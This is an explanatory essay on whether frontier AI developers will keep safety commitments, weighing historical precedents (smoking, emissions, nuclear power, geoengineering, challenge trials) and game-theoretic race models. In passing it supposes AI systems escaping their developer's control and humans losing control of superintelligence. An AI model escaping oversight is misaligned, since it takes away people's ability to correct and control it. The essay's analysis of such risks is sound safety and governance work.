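# Smoking, emissions, biological weapons and war as precedents for restraint by AI developers

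## The argument from past failures and the ideas it rests on

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. In 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models write software and do research, and the same abilities can help an attacker break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore adopt safeguards, measures that limit the harm an AI system can do. Some safeguards are technical, such as filters that block certain requests. Others are promises, for instance to delay a model or stop work on it if tests show it is too dangerous. Many of these promises are voluntary commitments, which a company makes in public and no law enforces.

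Keeping a safeguard can lose a developer time, customers and its lead over rivals. Accepting those losses is a form of restraint, which means not developing, using or selling something one could profit from, because of the harm it may do. People who doubt that developers will show restraint often point to history. *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a 2026 column in the Financial Times, makes this argument from carbon emissions and smoking. The American scientist Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer. Emissions continued, and smoking, which remained legal, has since killed hundreds of millions of people. The columnist expects AI to go the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the point about treaties in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The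 AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He asked, "How have those climate treaties gone?" and he thinks climate is a much easier problem than AI.

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. People knew that some practice did great harm.
2. They had the means to stop it.
3. They did not stop it in time.
4. AI development is like that practice in the respects that mattered.
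5. So people will abandon AI safeguards too.

The word "knew" needs care because one scientist's demonstration in 1856 is very different from a government's settled belief, and the length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

The claim that the means of restraint exist is also weaker for AI than it looks. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which offers a way to slow development. Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor, and as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes control can do more. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. If that happened, safeguards might still fail, but the cause would be a lack of means, so cases in which people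 could have stopped and didn't would be the wrong precedents.

The argument also depends on how the cases are chosen, since anyone who looks for failures will find them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a case in which people did hold back. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first one only after several vaccines had won approval by the usual route, apparently because of ethical concerns that review boards enforce. Whether or not it was wise, this was restraint despite a large potential benefit. A list of failures can show that people sometimes fail to hold back, but not how often. Estimating that requires a reference class, a set of past cases used to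 judge how likely something is in a new case, and it must include cases in which people held back.

### Who fails, and what counts as failing

"People" in those premises covers companies, governments and states, so the argument contains three claims: that companies will not restrain themselves, that governments will not restrain companies, and that states will not restrain each other. The Financial Times column makes all three, claiming that companies fight regulation whenever anyone attempts it, that governments barely affect the trends that matter most, and that there is no hope of global regulation of anything.

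Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another. A company that would lose too much by stopping alone may welcome a law that also stops its rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The employees' views may differ from their companies', but the letter at least shows that people can doubt their own company's capacity for restraint and still think restraint is possible.

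Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats the three levels separately. A company acting alone can slow down only while its lead lasts, or it can drop out and leave the danger to whoever continues. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic law, since states exist partly to solve coordination problems among private actors, and least hopeful about agreements between states, because no world government exists to enforce them. But the levels interact, since a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly.

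"Did not stop in time" is just as broad. It covers a practice that never stopped, one that stopped late, one that stopped only in part, such as in some countries or for some uses, and one that stopped and later resumed. These outcomes would differ greatly for AI. A safeguard might never exist, might arrive only after an accident, might bind only some developers, or might work for two years until a company drops it because a competitor has pulled ahead.

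The conclusion uses the word "abandon", which strictly applies only to safeguards that already existed, but the column's complaint about smoking and emissions is that societies were slow to act. Societies may be slow to adopt restraints and quick to give them up for the same reason, but that needs to be shown. How much delay matters also depends on the case. Acting late on cigarettes still prevents later deaths, but if the harm is a single irreversible catastrophe, stopping after it has happened is no better than never stopping.

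### Why actors who see the harm may carry on

Two ideas from economics explain how a harmful practice can continue without anyone being ignorant or wicked. The first is the externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. When a factory dumps waste in a river, its owner pays for labour and materials but not for the losses of people who fish downstream. The owner therefore produces more than if the factory had to cover those losses.

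A collective action problem is a situation in which all would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. The people who decide are also among those who suffer. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe AI development as a problem of this kind, in which each company or country has reason to race for the advantage of being first, while uncoordinated development may raise the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A race dynamic is the resulting pressure to cut precautions because a rival may get ahead.

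An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from a risky kind of model or press on with it. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A presses on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to press on or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by pressing on and 3 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by holding back. Pressing on is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both press on and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

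Now suppose that if anyone presses on, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each developer 30. That is an expected loss of 3 apiece, and it is the same whether one presses on or both do. Every cell drops by 3 except the one in which both hold back:

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A presses on** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too (3 against 2). If B presses on, A still does better to press on (−2 against −3). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can settle for a rabbit alone. The game also involves an externality, because a developer that presses on alone counts its own expected loss of 3 but ignores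 the 3 it imposes on its rival.

Which outcome the developers reach depends on what they believe. Restraint is stable only if the expected loss from a catastrophe is greater than 2, the extra that a developer would otherwise gain by pressing on alone. If a catastrophe means a loss of 30, its probability must be above one in fifteen, or about 6.7%. A developer that puts the risk at 5% will press on whatever its rival does, and the rival, however worried, then does better to press on too. Beliefs about the rival also matter, though developers need less trust in each other when both think the technology is more dangerous. At a 10% risk, A does better to hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. At a 20% risk, A only has to think there is a better than one-in-five chance that B will.

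Formal models of the AI race show the same switch between a prisoner's dilemma and a game with two stable outcomes. Abraham and colleagues imagine two countries that can develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks) at a normal or an accelerated pace. Let F be the value of developing it first, S the value of coming second, x the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats an accelerating one, and c the loss to each country if either accelerates. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(F − S) is greater than c. When it is smaller, the outcome is stable if both countries keep to the normal pace or if both accelerate. Each country will still accelerate if it expects the other to, so Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification, which lets parties to an agreement check that the others are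 keeping it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how high the risk of losing control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) must be to make mutual restraint stable. A 10% risk is enough if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, and a 1% risk is enough if it would be ninety-nine times as bad.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker result by starting from a race already under way. If the rival is pressing on anyway, the danger exists whatever one does, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the second table, for example, A gains 1 by joining in when B presses on, and would still gain 1 if the catastrophe meant a loss of 3,000. Tan's model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. In this model, a bigger catastrophe doesn't slow the race,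 and neither does a warning shot, meaning a visible accident or harm, short of catastrophe, that changes what people will accept. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, in which both sides can still choose before the race begins. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether, in the AI race, a rival might still hold back if we do.

Part of the argument from past failures, though, assumes that a second developer joining the race adds no danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers both possibilities for AI systems that design their own successors. If the risks are not additive, the developers are like two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, a flammable house will burn down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds this outcome crazy and suspects that people would reach it only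 by habit, having long burned candles too small to matter. If the risks are additive and large enough, continuing is a mistake even for a developer acting alone.

The two-developer example also depends on how much risk a second racer adds. If a second racer doubles the chance of catastrophe to 20%, a mutual race gives each developer −5, while holding back against a rival who races still gives −3. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does. When a second racer adds no risk, joining the race improves a developer's outcome by only 1, so joining becomes the worse choice once it adds more than about 3.3 percentage points of risk. Conitzer guesses that the truth lies somewhere between the two extremes, so the amount of added risk is one of the more important unknowns in the debate.

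Real rivals are also unequal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which the leading state prefers to pause while the state behind sees an opportunity and races. In their model, too, each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be, and it can be wrong about that.

The argument from past failures could prove right partly because people believe it. Carlsmith points out that where two outcomes are stable, expecting the other side to defect can help make it happen. A developer persuaded by history that everyone eventually drops their safeguards has a reason to drop its own early.

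### What makes an analogy good

A past failure in a prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence about a stag hunt, even if the two look similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy: two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably or plausibly has it too. Counting the similarities does not show whether such an argument is strong. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they too might have inhabitants, but he had no way of knowing which of these similarities, if any, were relevant to life.

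A pharmacologist named Schaumann drew a better analogy in 1934. He was testing a compound whose chemical structure resembled morphine's, and saw that it made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also kill pain, and it did. Both similarities plausibly bore on how the drug acts in the body. The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this idea into two requirements for arguments from analogy. Causes must link the shared features to the feature one wants to infer, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to those causes.

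A past failure of restraint is a good analogy for AI only if AI shares whatever caused that failure. For example, the fact that AI and cigarettes both make money is relevant if money kept cigarettes on sale. The same test applies to differences. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, observes that tobacco companies responded to unwelcome evidence by sowing doubt, whereas large AI companies talk freely about the future risks of their products. This difference seriously weakens the analogy if doubt delayed action on smoking, but it hardly matters if the cause was profit and would have delayed action just as much with a fully informed public.

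The argument also needs less support if its conclusion is weaker. A single well-matched precedent may be enough to show that developers *might* drop their safeguards, and that governments should plan for it. Showing that developers *will* drop them takes far more support. More precedents help less than one would expect if restraint failed for a different reason in each, because a case counts only if AI shares its particular cause.

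Smoking, greenhouse gas emissions, biological weapons and war are useful partly because each brings a different suspected cause to the front:

- Smoking tests whether knowledge of harm restrains a company that profits from the product.
- Emissions test whether many actors will bear a cost now for a benefit that all of them share.
- Biological weapons test whether a ban holds when cheating is hard to see.
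- War tests whether rivals hold back when they fear each other.

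## The view that AI safeguards will be dropped

Pessimists think a developer can adopt safeguards sincerely and still drop them once keeping them means losing to a rival or cutting off customers who rely on its product.

A long catalogue of precedents, posted on LessWrong in January 2026 and written with extensive help from AI, collects examples of both pressures. In professional sport, a clean athlete whose rivals take drugs can either take them too or lose, even if every athlete would prefer a clean sport. Fishing companies could see the danger of overfishing North Atlantic cod but still drove the stock to commercial collapse, because another crew could catch any fish that one crew left. These cases resemble the first version of the two-developer example, in which pressing on was better whatever the other side did.

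The catalogue deliberately lists failures because it is about how superintelligence could go wrong. But two of its entries, plantation slavery and leaded petrol, were eventually banned, though only after enormous harm.

### Why technology is hard to contain

In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) compares fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) and AI. In all four cases, people have answered calls for restraint by arguing that if we don't build this, someone else will, and we'll be at their mercy. Bess considers climate treaties, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic weapons steps in the right direction that fell far short. He blames this mostly on a world in which every nation fends for itself. That record gives little reason to count on states to postpone a dangerous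 technology until it is safe.

Bess still thinks concerted action could meet these dangers, through international institutions that grow stronger until about 2150. Even if he is right, his remedy could come too late for AI. In 2022 he estimated that machines with a broad range of human abilities were three to five decades away, and progress since then has been much faster than that estimate implied.

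In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps even close down a technology. They think history suggests containment is unlikely to succeed, because almost every foundational technology, from the plough to the telephone, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. Its makers also lose control over what people do with it. In an excerpt published in 2025, Suleyman recounts that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted to play music.

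Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI to be harder to contain than earlier technologies. It has uses almost everywhere, improves very quickly, can let a small group have a large effect on the world, and increasingly acts on its own. States want it for power, companies want it for money, and researchers publish much of what they learn. A developer that holds back therefore removes only one of many sources of supply.

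The historical rule is weaker than it looks, because a technology counts as foundational only after it has spread, so one that people contained early would probably never make the list. Some of the supporting history is also doubtful. According to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, Suleyman uses the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing as an example of failed containment. But Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds little evidence that the Ottomans ever had a comprehensive ban, and suspects that Europeans told the story to explain the empire's supposed backwardness.

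A technology can also spread without losing its safeguards. Planes and cars spread around the world, and Suleyman and Bhaskar themselves observe that fewer planes crash and that cars have become cleaner and safer. A pessimist can answer that engineers made planes safer by studying crashes, which killed hundreds of people at a time but left others alive to learn from them. That method fails if the first serious AI accident is global.

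In November 2025 Suleyman took charge of a new team at Microsoft that aims to build superintelligence. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability, and that Suleyman called accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". His own book gives reasons to doubt voluntary commitments of this kind.

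The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a broader claim, called the technological completion conjecture. In the version Sandberg quotes, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters flew a few centuries later. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. If the conjecture is true, a ban on a dangerous capability can only delay its development.

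The usual objection is that technology is path-dependent, meaning that what people develop next depends on what they already have and on the investments, standards and laws that have grown up around it. Sandberg says the conjecture in a sense denies this, but he adds that most discussion of path dependence covers fairly short spans of history, whereas the conjecture is about the whole future. Path dependence and the conjecture could therefore both be true. Bess rejects technological inevitability and gives the example of passenger aircraft. Concorde flew faster than sound in the 1970s, but it was too expensive for airlines to run, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. This is a good argument against the view that every feasible technology spreads, but not against the conjecture, since people did obtain the capability for supersonic passenger flight.

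It matters more for AI safeguards that the conjecture has no dates in it. A safeguard that held back a dangerous capability for thirty years while researchers built a defence would have succeeded, and the conjecture would still be true. This is why Sandberg cares about the order of inventions. He argues that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that struck the New World. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, so it can't prove that stopping research is impossible.

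### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the pessimists' reasoning mathematically. In its model, developers choose how careful to be, whereas in the two-developer example they could only hold back or press on.

Each of *n* teams tries to build the first powerful AI. A team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

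Only the winner's precautions matter after that. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

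The maximum *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is large, differences in skill between teams usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety, but if it is close to 0, the team that skimps most wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because it gets *s* on average from its own project and *s*(1 − *e*) from a rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster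 for nothing, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

If all the capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how careful it can be. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake it, which is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and there is a 70% chance of disaster.

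In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. It chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
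| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the chance of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With *μ* = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

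In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, AI development is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. The enmity between teams and the importance of skill determine whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research at the time was close to the safest case, since people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can test each other's released models, so they probably know considerably more about where they stand.

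These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Another is that the race has one winner and then ends, whereas real developers release model after model and can earn money from second place. A third is that no law or agreement requires teams to take precautions.

The enmity figures matter most. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival safely building the same technology to be as bad as a catastrophe. That is hard to believe of two companies if the catastrophe would kill their own staff, and somewhat easier to believe of hostile states. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the danger disappears entirely once enmity falls to 0.5.

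Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that full precautions remove all the risk, which no developer can promise today, and that a team that loses the race can't cause a disaster. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. A developer that underestimates the danger would take more shortcuts than the model predicts.

### Systems that become too costly to switch off

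A developer with no rivals could still drop a safeguard because of entrenchment. As people and institutions build their work around a system, switching it off becomes more disruptive, so it takes a greater danger to justify a shutdown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in a model could cost its developer 100 and withdrawing the model would cost 1. The developer should then withdraw it if the chance of that harm is above 1%. Two years later, the model runs payrolls and hospital rotas, and withdrawing it would cost 20. The developer now keeps it running at any risk below 20%, even if its estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

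The LessWrong catalogue has several examples from outside AI. One is the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989 and sets the rules that the internet's networks use to direct traffic to each other. Its designers assumed that participants would be trustworthy and built in no security, so one faulty or malicious message can send a whole country's traffic astray. Engineers can't switch the protocol off to replace it without cutting off the internet, so they add partial fixes. Governments have a similar problem with very large banks. They can legally close one, but they tend to rescue it when its collapse would freeze credit across the economy.

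OpenAI encountered a mild form of entrenchment in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users had grown very attached to GPT-4o or had built their work around it. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

The episode is limited evidence about safeguards, because OpenAI was replacing a product and had not declared GPT-4o too dangerous to offer. It also retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protests only delayed the withdrawal by about six months. Still, a newer model was ready to replace GPT-4o, and few institutions depended on it as they depend on a payment system. Withdrawing a model that had no substitute and that companies relied on for their daily operations would be much harder.

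Competition can entrench a model, because a developer that withdraws it may lose customers to a rival for good. But if the rival's model does the same job, society can manage without the withdrawn one, so a government that orders the withdrawal does less damage. Withdrawal would do the most damage if all the leading models shared a flaw, because none could then replace the others.

Entrenchment also suggests that developers are more likely to break a promise to withdraw a model than a promise to test one before release. Testing can delay a new model and disappoint people who were looking forward to it, but withdrawing an old model breaks things that already work.

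### Whether restraint always fails

The pessimists' own sources don't support the claim that restraint always fails. In the race model, every team takes full precautions under some conditions, even without an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest ways to reach safer outcomes, including merging teams, building trust and agreeing not to race to the bottom. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible" but add in the next sentence that it must be. They later set out ten steps towards it.

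Sandberg's survey of past technology bans found that they tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption through export controls, but code was too easy to send across borders. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. Sandberg found no ban that worked completely, though some worked well enough to matter.

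Frontier AI has features from both lists. Many developers badly want to build it, but doing so requires enormous data centres, at least until better algorithms reduce that need.

The better-supported claim is that restraint fails when it requires a large sacrifice and nothing binds rivals to do the same. This is still bad news for AI, because a voluntary commitment to delay or stop work usually meets both conditions. If the claim is right, developers will keep safeguards that require little sacrifice, such as filters that few customers notice, and will drop more demanding ones as rivals catch up. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause fits that pattern. Promises that apply only if rivals make them too should last longer, as should laws that bind every developer in a market. The claim would be doubtful if a developer kept a safeguard that required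 a large sacrifice for years while less careful rivals overtook it.

A treaty can be written to take effect only once enough states have joined, which weakens the pessimist's objection that binding everyone is itself an act of restraint and requires some state to give up an advantage first. The harder problem is that a state may join and then cheat.

Inspections could verify a rival's precautions, but they may also reveal how capable its systems are. In the race model, knowledge of capabilities makes teams take more risks. The model doesn't show that inspections would backfire, since its teams have no agreement to enforce and can't respond to each other's precautions. But secrecy also causes problems, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it interferes with the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

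## The view that dangerous technologies can be held back

The opposite view is that people hold technologies back all the time and seldom notice. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued for it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), addressing readers who feared that AI might kill everyone but thought that slowing it down was futile or extreme. She found it odd that these readers would spend a decade trying to design a superhuman machine that was perfectly good, yet thought it far too ambitious to persuade others not to build a bad one.

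### Why restraint may be ordinary

Grace starts with machines that nobody wants. Engineers could build a machine that spreads caviar on roads, but they don't because it would be useless. Grace puts an AI that would probably kill its makers in the same category. If the makers understood the danger, they would have no economic incentive to build it. But they may not understand the danger, or they may think the risk is worth taking.

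The argument therefore also depends on examples of valuable technologies being held back. Grace lists about ten areas where worries about safety or ethics seem to have made research or adoption much slower than it could have been, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

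Some of the entries on the list are weaker examples. France banned fracking, but it boomed in the United States, and farmers across the Americas grow genetically modified crops on a huge scale. Restraint in some countries helps when the harm is local, as with polluted groundwater, but it helps much less if a single developer anywhere can endanger everyone. Grace also concedes that nuclear and biological weapons may not be very useful.

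Penicillin is a different kind of evidence because nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. But hardly anyone in 1928 knew what the mould was worth, whereas investors in AI have, or believe they have, a fairly good idea of what they are buying.

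Grace also thinks coordination can take more forms than people usually imagine, which is a treaty that every country signs and is tempted to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand simply because people know it would be bad for them. People who find Victorian clothes beautiful still don't wear them to the shops, because it would be weird. Other norms survive because people punish those who break them, and sometimes also those who don't join in the punishing. If AI is a bad bet for whoever builds it, good information might be most of what is needed to stop people from building it. Otherwise, stigma might reduce the number of people willing to work on it, and governments with similar interests might pass similar laws without negotiating.

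Stigma works less well when a few holdouts are enough to do the damage, because the researchers who don't mind it stay in the field. Carlsmith adds that a developer who thinks the risk is imaginary wouldn't even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

Grace argues that a developer need not race even when a rival is already racing. In the two-developer example, A could do nothing to make B's work safer, but one of Grace's models assumes that half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The rival spends nothing on safety and is a little more likely to waste a good outcome. Even so, putting everything into safety and letting the rival win is better in this model than racing, because a rival who is halfway to full safety is a better prospect than an even chance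 of winning unsafely oneself. The result depends on the rival actually using the safety work, and Grace doesn't claim that the model is good, only that it is better than the intuition that one must race.

### Projects that governments and inventors gave up

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has surveyed the history more widely. One selection from the survey has 17 entries, several of which cover multiple related projects. Maas calls it a small sample of a much larger group of candidates.

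Radiological weapons are among the better examples. They would scatter radioactive material, known at the time as "death dust", over an area without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all took an interest in them and all gave them up, despite deep distrust between the rivals and a failed attempt to ban the weapons by treaty. But all three countries also had nuclear bombs, so the sacrifice was probably small. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima was never carried out either, but that was probably a small sacrifice too, because the bomb had no obvious use.

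Inventors and investors avoided mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This shows that legal uncertainty can hold back a profitable machine even when no such law exists, but it isn't an example of people giving up profit because of the harm a machine might do.

Many of the other entries have the same problem. French hovertrains were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among officials, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Maas acknowledges this, and attributes only a few of the decisions to genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure. Even so, Maas thinks states and companies have held back more often than one would expect from their narrow interests, and that people underestimate how often because unbuilt technologies are hard to count.

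Maas also argues that one country or institution could more easily stop alone when a project needed many years of work, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. Stopping was also easier when a single institution controlled the project or the public disliked it. Maas judges these conditions absent or weaker for AI. The biggest difference is probably that AI developers can sell each model while they build the next.

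### Three technologies with a high price for holding back

AI Impacts tried to separate restraint from lack of interest. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the first three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

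The geoengineering proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that less sunlight warms the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. A large country alone could gain tens of billions of dollars a year. Large countries still don't do it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. One reason people give for opposing the experiments is the lack of safety evidence, which the experiments would supply.

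The restraint has lasted for decades, but it is not complete. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The balloons were too few to cool the planet, but they show that a norm among scientists does little to restrain an entrepreneur who doesn't need their approval.

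Nuclear power is the case with the clearest losses. The study of nuclear power, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars a year by resisting the technology, along with thousands or tens of thousands of lives, because nuclear plants cause little air pollution. Some governments rejected it outright, while others wrote safety rules that made new plants too expensive to build. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed at about a fifth since the late 1980s.

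Part of the reason is that the restraint reinforced itself. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new capacity by a constant fraction, because builders learned from experience. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and the scope for small experiments with designs, so builders learned less and costs stayed high. A government that wanted to reverse the policy now would have to make up for decades of lost practice. If AI worked the same way, limits on the use of a dangerous system would also slow the development of its successors.

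Medical ethics held back human challenge trials through the most urgent part of the pandemic, despite the lives at stake. Rick Korzekwa, who summarized the lessons of the three cases for AI Impacts, suspects that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company. Companies can treat a fine as a business expense, but few executives would risk their company's reputation and survival.

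#### How the restraint worked

Regulators' incentives help explain why restraint could hold against such large benefits. People blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit for approvals that go well and rarely blame them for benefits lost when they refuse. Regulators therefore tend to refuse.

Small scientific communities matter most early on, when the public and politicians look to them to learn what is acceptable. They can also change course quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Restraint that depends on a few respected people may end if one of them changes their mind.

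Warning shots also helped, though Korzekwa isn't sure how much. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But people who oppose something for other reasons will also cite a memorable disaster. People also don't always draw the lesson an engineer would. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster was a good argument for making reactors safer, but much of the public concluded that there shouldn't be any.

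A shock can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Americans feared that a larger one might carry nuclear warheads. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* reports that within a year Congress had put billions of dollars into education, and that by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Sputnik had hurt nobody, but Americans were frightened by a rival's success. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might therefore lead to restraint, while an impressive cyberattack by a rival state's AI might speed up the race, even if the two systems were equally dangerous.

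#### Who stood to gain

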